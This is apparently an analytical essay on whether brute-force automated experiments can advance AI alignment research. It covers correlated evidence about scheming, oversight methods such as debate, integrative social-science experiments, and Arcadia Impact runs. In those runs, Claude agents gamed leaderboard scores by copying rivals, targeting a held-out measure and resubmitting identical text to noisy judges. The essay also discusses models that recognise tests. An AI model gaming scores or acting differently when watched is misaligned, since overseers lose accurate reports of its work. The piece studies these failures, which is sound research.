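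Even if every result is correct as far as it goes, the developer still has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all give evidence that a new model isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the developer starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that after reading all ten, the developer still sees a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the papers is informative. The probability of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or roughly 10%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 10%.

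A standard formula shows the same limit for measurements. Suppose that n results each estimate the same quantity, that each has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², and averaging divides the total by n². The variance of the average is therefore

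σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the variance approaches rσ². The table uses a correlation of 0.3 and a σ² of 1.

| Results | Variance if independent | Variance if r = 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 3.3 |

A thousand correlated results give little more information than three independent ones. A reader who treats them as independent will report a margin of error about 17 times too small. With ten results, the reported margin would be about half what it should be. A larger sweep therefore makes the overconfidence worse while barely improving the estimate.

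As with benchmarks, using more varied methods helps far more than collecting more results. If researchers divided the thousand results equally between two methods with unrelated errors, the variance would fall from 0.30 to 0.15.

Bowkis and colleagues don't measure r for human or automated research. They acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions and biases, but they expect r to be higher for agents with the same weights and training data. Maier provides some evidence for this, reporting that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. About two-thirds of the 936 agents ran on Claude models. A developer could reduce the problem at little expense by using models from several companies. That wouldn't remove errors that all the models had learned from the same scientific literature, or that came from using the same tests.

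The argument is also weaker for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety, because a large, repetitive sweep can be a good way to find failures even when it is a poor way to rule them out. If a thousand similar tests find no deception, they may all have missed it for the same reason. But if one test shows the model deceiving its overseers and researchers confirm the result, that finding holds even if every other test found no deception.

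### Sweeping over ways to check the work

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual alignment research is hard to evaluate but thinks automated experiments could make it easier. These experiments could test methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which answer is right.

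Researchers can test such a method on questions whose answers they already know. One AI argues for the true answer and another for a false one, and the researchers measure how often someone who doesn't know the subject picks the true one. Carlsmith also suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. For philosophy, where few answers are settled, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and count the mistakes that people find with an AI's help.

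Each of these experiments turns part of a fuzzy question into a number, so agents could try thousands of ways to run a debate or divide up a difficult judgement. If a method worked well across many subjects, researchers would have some reason to trust it on questions they couldn't check. This approach is the most promising use of brute force on fuzzy tasks, because agents only have to find procedures that improve other people's judgement and don't need good judgement about the final question themselves.

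The score may again be invalid, because people who learn to find planted mistakes may still miss the ones a model makes naturally. Carlsmith himself leaves open how far these methods can go, and doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even with AI systems debating it for them. Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting a hard question into easier ones often leaves some that still need expert judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is. Existing methods also lack a satisfactory way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

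Even so, they propose many of the same experiments. They would test whether non-experts with AI help can match experts, and whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to catch them. The first team could plant the same false assumption in ten papers and check whether the second team counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

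## Whether a search can find or repair its own question

Defenders of brute force can reply that researchers don't need to start with a good question. If experiments cost almost nothing, researchers can start with a rough question, run a wide range of experiments, and learn from the results what they should have asked. Eventually, they might let agents choose the questions too. Brute force would then displace careful framing, as it displaced hand-built chess knowledge in Sutton's essay.

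Suppose that researchers want to know why a chatbot caves to its users. They vary many conditions at once: the subject, the length of the conversation, whether the user claims to be an expert, whether the user sounds upset, and whether the chatbot has already given an answer. They find that it caves in 10% of conversations if it hasn't answered yet and in 60% if it has, while the user's tone makes no difference. So they drop tone and narrow the question to why the chatbot abandons answers it has already given. Then they check the pattern in new conversations, since testing many conditions will turn up some patterns by chance. The researchers didn't have to guess in advance that earlier answers were the important factor, only to include them among the conditions they varied.

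That example is invented, but social scientists have used the same procedure on a real dispute.

### Experiments that do not add up

The complaint that led them to it comes from Newell (1973), *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, a commentary on a set of psychology papers he admired. Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as nature versus nurture. They seemed to him to be playing twenty questions, taking up one yes-or-no question after another. But the questions never got settled, and he wrote that matters "simply become muddier and muddier". For example, psychologists had spent 18 years and hundreds of papers on why people who hear different words in each ear find it easier to report one ear's words first, and the latest paper offered yet another explanation. Newell doubted that thirty more years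 and 300 more excellent papers would add up to a science of the mind.

AI agents can now write 300 papers in a few weeks, so his complaint applies more strongly to them. Most of the 936 studies by alphaXiv's agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built, which makes the studies' results hard to combine.

Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write programs that carried out an entire experimental task, study one complex task such as chess until they understood all of it, or build a single program that performed many small tasks. Each remedy requires more theory before the next experiment, so his complaint supports careful framing at least as well as it supports larger sweeps.

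### Mapping a whole space of experiments

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same complaint but proposes a sweep. In a typical study, researchers change one or two factors and hold the rest fixed at values they often don't report. When two studies disagree, nobody can tell whether one is wrong or whether they tested different situations. The paper would have researchers list every factor that might matter and treat each one as a dimension, so that every possible experiment is a point in a space. The researchers then run experiments spread across the space and build a model that predicts the results of the rest.

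Researchers can't run every possible experiment, since even 20 yes-or-no factors give more than a million combinations. They can sample experiments at random, or use a model to select the ones that would improve it most.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tried the approach on the question of whether a group is better off when its members can punish one another. Researchers had argued about this for decades, and more than 2,500 papers had addressed it, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). In a public goods game, each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. If four people play and the fund doubles, each coin contributed returns half a coin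 to every player. The group gains, but the contributor loses half a coin, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. In some versions, players can punish one another by spending some of their own coins to take coins away from someone else.

The experiment followed the steps of the chatbot example:

- **Vary many conditions.** Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of the game, including its length, the size of the group, and whether players could chat. They ran the games in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish.
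- **See what changes the outcome.** They fitted a model to the first 160 pairs. Punishment had raised the group's earnings by as much as 43% in some settings and cut them by as much as 44% in others.
- **Drop what doesn't matter.** They shuffled each feature's values at random among a set of new games and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Features that made little difference became candidates for removal.
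- **Restate the question.** They stopped asking whether punishment works and asked when it does.
- **Confirm on new data.** The new games had 20 randomly chosen settings, which the researchers had registered in advance and ran 8 to 12 times each.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled |
|---|---|
| Whether players can chat | 60% |
| Whether coins start in the shared fund or with the players | 18% |
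| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Whether players can also reward one another | 4.6% |
| How much a punishment takes away for each coin spent | About 0% |

A sweep of 160 pairs can provide some evidence about so many features because each pair is used to assess all of them. Each yes-or-no feature, such as chat, was present in roughly half the pairs, whatever else varied.

On the new settings, the model's squared error was 53% lower than if it had always predicted the average result. The reduction was only 2% for the combined forecast of 53 academics and 5% for that of 500 laypeople. No individual forecaster beat the model. There were only 20 settings, and the model's lead over the academics' combined forecast fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the result favours sweeping over expert judgement, at least for working out how known factors combine. The features of punishment that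 researchers had studied most, such as its cost and severity, hardly mattered, though Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have missed an effect.

A sweep can also show that a question rested on a mistake. Almaatouq and colleagues describe a study reporting that cues too brief or too well hidden to notice can still change how people trade speed for accuracy. Other researchers then ran nearly 5,000 small versions of the experiment, randomising 16 of its features. The cues had an effect only in the versions where people could consciously see them.

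### What people still had to choose

Alsobay and colleagues took their 14 features from 25 years of papers, not from a sweep. Most of those papers had changed one factor at a time. Almaatouq and colleagues accept that researchers must pick the dimensions from an infinite set of possibilities, and that one-at-a-time experiments can come first when a topic is new.

This also affects their cost estimate. They reckon that exploring about 100 points paper by paper costs tens of millions of dollars, nearly all of it for researchers' labour, and that one large experiment could cover the same points for about $2 million, even if it needed ten times as much data. But the $2 million doesn't include the earlier papers that showed which dimensions to use, and for a recent worry about AI systems, those papers may not exist.

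The choice of outcome measure mattered even more. Punishment raised contributions to the shared fund from 73% to 80% of players' coins in the first set of games, and by about as much in the second. But it lowered the groups' earnings on average, because punishing takes coins from both the punisher and the punished player. If Alsobay and colleagues had scored the games by contributions alone, they would have concluded that punishment works, and 360 experimental conditions would have made them very sure of it. They also measured earnings because earlier researchers had argued that the losses from enforcing cooperation can outweigh its benefits, which they could not have learned from the contributions data.

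Almaatouq and colleagues reply that the first map doesn't have to be right. If two experiments at the same point give different results, a dimension is missing, and if experiments at very different points give the same result, researchers can probably drop some dimensions. They can then redraw the map and repeat the sweep. This is a good way to correct the dimensions, because the results contain evidence about them. It helps much less with correcting the choice of outcome, because a badly chosen outcome can still be perfectly predictable.

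Researchers who drop dimensions from a search can discard ones that matter. Starting the coins in the shared fund made punishment more effective when players could contribute any amount, and less effective when they had to contribute all or nothing. If the two effects had been equally large, they would have averaged to zero, and researchers who looked only at averages would have discarded a feature that mattered in every game. They have to test combinations before they drop anything, and with 13 features besides punishment there are already 78 pairs.

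The psychologist Sebastian Musslick and his co-authors raise a different worry, that such designs commit researchers too early. In many areas nobody yet knows which kind of experiment best captures what they want to study, and investing heavily in mapping one kind may discourage people from inventing others. Alignment researchers could map every variation of a multiple-choice test for honesty and never discover that they should have been watching models at work. Almaatouq, the senior researcher on the punishment study, is cautious about extending a map too far, and told MIT Sloan that policymakers who want to know how an intervention would work in their own setting should run a new experiment of this kind there.

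### Knowing when the list is complete

Researchers who can't list everything that might matter may still be able to tell when they have listed enough. Wentworth (2021), in *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. Billions of things might affect it, including the weather, the phase of the moon and the footsteps of foxes. They find that when they fix about a dozen of these, such as the angle of the slope and the weight of the sled, the sled reaches the same speed every time.

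The scientists have now ruled out the foxes without testing them, because if the speed never varies once the dozen variables are fixed, it can't vary with the foxes. Similarly, if they can predict the speed to within 1%, everything they left out can account for only the remaining 1%. Other variables may still affect the dozen, as rain affects the surface of the slope, but they have no further influence on the speed once the dozen are fixed.

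Unexplained variation can guide a search before anyone knows what is missing. In another of Wentworth's examples, some of a biologist's yeast cultures flourish while others die, even though she prepared them all the same way. She measures and controls everything she can think of until she finds that the age of the starting cells explains most of the difference. An alignment researcher could begin the same way, with a model that lies in some conversations and tells the truth in others that look the same. Agents could do much of this work, since they can measure how much variation remains after each attempt to explain it.

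Such a hunt isn't always necessary. One reader noted in a review of the essay that most medical researchers only want to know whether one treatment helps with one condition. The August sweeps had a similarly practical aim.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers may hold something constant by accident. If they have only tested sleds at ordinary air pressure, their predictions may be perfect at that pressure and still fail in a vacuum. Wentworth answers that a condition that is the same in every laboratory will usually be the same outside too, so the results will still work in practice.

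Some alignment failures depend on a factor that a search may never vary, such as whether the model is being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, its behaviour could look completely predictable across a million experiments, even though it might behave differently once deployed. Researchers can make some tests more realistic than others and compare the results, but only after someone has suspected the problem.

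### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

None of this shows whether agents themselves will notice that they are working on the wrong question. Three automated runs that the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact described in 2026 come closer to testing this directly. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A leaderboard ranked the submissions by score, and the agents could read one another's work. Partway through, the researchers copied the agents' conversations and asked the copies what they were trying to achieve. Another model rated how well the answers and the agents' behaviour matched the researchers' aim.

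One task was to teach a model groups of linked concepts, so that it could fill in a missing member of a group, without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The transcripts showed that some agents had drifted from the aim. One had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had given up on the public measure and was optimizing directly for the held-out one. A third had decided the differences between the top scores were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. It said it would have stopped much sooner without the competition. These lapses barely harmed the final result, but a researcher who looked only at the score would have missed them.

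The second run went best because of a mistake that made its score too easy. The task was about how well an effect of training lasts when a model is trained further, and the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then built harder measures of their own, improved their methods against those, and arrived at what the researchers considered a correct and useful result. When the researchers repeated the run with one agent fewer, the agents again concluded that the score was useless and built harder tests.

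The third task was to gather evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on the opinions of AI safety researchers and to write a blog post arguing for it. AI judges scored the post, but their scores were so noisy that the same text received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. The agents discovered the noise and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. Like the August agents that re-ran unchanged models, they had found a sensible way to raise a score, since ten tries with a noisy judge can raise the score more than a modest improvement to the text would.

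The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed how the score was calculated, and gave them a better, human-written draft. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. Agents behaved much the same way in a second run with a different model, more time and no interventions. One agent started collecting real data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

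Arcadia's researchers think the agents in the second run did better work because they could no longer pursue the task as literally stated and were free to pursue its intent. If so, a fixed score can discourage reframing, because an agent that can still raise its score has little reason to ask whether the score measures the right thing. A sweep might then benefit from a rule that periodically stops the contest and has the agents propose a better measure.

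Another explanation is that the second task was easier to reframe. An agent that knows an effect is meant to last can make the test harder by training the model for longer or in other ways. There is no such obvious next step for a persuasive blog post. On the second task, the agents replaced the measure but kept the question people had given them. Removing the score isn't enough by itself, since the agents in the shadow evaluations had no score to optimize and still produced papers that the reviewers rejected.

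Three cases can't separate these explanations. The tasks differed in subject, in how noisy their scores were, and in how clearly people stated the aim. A repeat of the same task shows that the behaviour is reproducible, but adds little about other tasks. In the blog task, the researchers fixed the conclusion in advance, which they admit may have encouraged the agents to treat it as a game. Their later requests for better research also conflicted with the original instruction to maximise the score. A fairer test would give many teams the same task, half with a score they can max out in an hour and half with one they can't.

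### Proposals to automate framing

In their August study, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for it. They propose several tools that would do parts of the problem framing, but have not built them.

A forecaster would predict which new failures the next generation of models is likely to show, based on how developers plan to train it, what it will be able to do, and what went wrong in earlier versions. Designers could train the forecaster by giving it only what people knew about one generation and checking its predictions against the failures of the next. Researchers would then know what to test for first, and perhaps which training data to leave out. The main weakness is that there is little history to train on, because there have been only a few generations of capable models. The record also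 contains only failures that someone noticed, so the forecaster would learn to predict the kinds of failures people tend to find.

A second tool would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a full evaluation, realistic enough that the model would struggle to recognise it as a test. This could save a lot of work, but a few transcripts rarely show exactly what the failure is. If a chatbot praises three bad poems, it may be flattering the user, avoiding an argument, or unable to tell good poems from bad. Each explanation calls for a different evaluation. The tool could write all three with little effort, and researchers could look for conversations in which the explanations predict different behaviour. Someone would still have to notice that something was wrong in the first transcript.

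Some failures are so rare that testers may need millions of conversations to see one, which is too many for agents comparing hundreds of training methods. Chen and colleagues suggest developing ways to estimate the risk of such failures without having to observe one. A good estimate would give the agents a usable score, but researchers would find the estimate very hard to check.

Chen and colleagues also hope that their proposed forecasters of experimental results can learn not just which methods are promising, but when to abandon an experiment and which quick measurements predict slow outcomes. Choosing a quick measurement to stand in for a slow outcome is a framing decision. Unlike most framing decisions, researchers can check this one by running some of the slow experiments to the end.

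### Scoring the questions

All these proposals face a regress. Agents that search over questions need a way to score them, just as agents that search over training methods need a way to score methods. That score can be a bad match for what people want, as a benchmark can. Researchers could search for a better way to score questions, but they would need another score to compare the options, so at some point somebody has to decide what matters without relying on a search.

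The best reply is that good questions can be recognized later, because other researchers build on them and the answers prove useful. Agents could learn from this record which questions tend to be worth asking, much as students do from the history of a field.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried this with citations. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. It was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. They then used this model as a judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model proposed several ideas at a time, the judge compared each with all the others, and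 an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's on predicted impact, which doesn't show that they were useful in practice.

This is progress on the regress, because the score comes from what thousands of researchers later cited and nobody had to define a good question. But an abstract usually reports the answer as well as the question, so the judge may have learned to recognise successful results, which don't exist yet when someone is deciding what to study. Mistaken ideas can also attract many citations. For years, researchers who tested the serotonin transporter gene as a cause of depression would have cited the earlier tests, so a judge trained on that literature might well have recommended more of them.

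Prediction is a stricter measure of usefulness than citation. In the punishment study, a feature counted as useful if it improved forecasts of new games, however popular it had been with researchers. Alignment researchers could likewise rate questions by how much the answers help them predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tried. That would end the regress, because most of them already share the aim of making such predictions.

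Human researchers face the same regress. They have no score for questions either, and they learn what is worth asking from what proved useful before. If that is enough for people, an agent with access to the same record could in principle learn it.

The delay is harder to get around. Agents in the August study got a score soon after each half-hour of training. If it takes two years to learn whether a question was worth asking, a search over questions gets five rounds in a decade. The wait would be shorter for many alignment failures, because developers can see within weeks how a chatbot treats its users and whether their tests predicted it. But if the question is whether a model would deceive its overseers once the stakes were high enough, the score arrives only after someone has trusted the model with those stakes.
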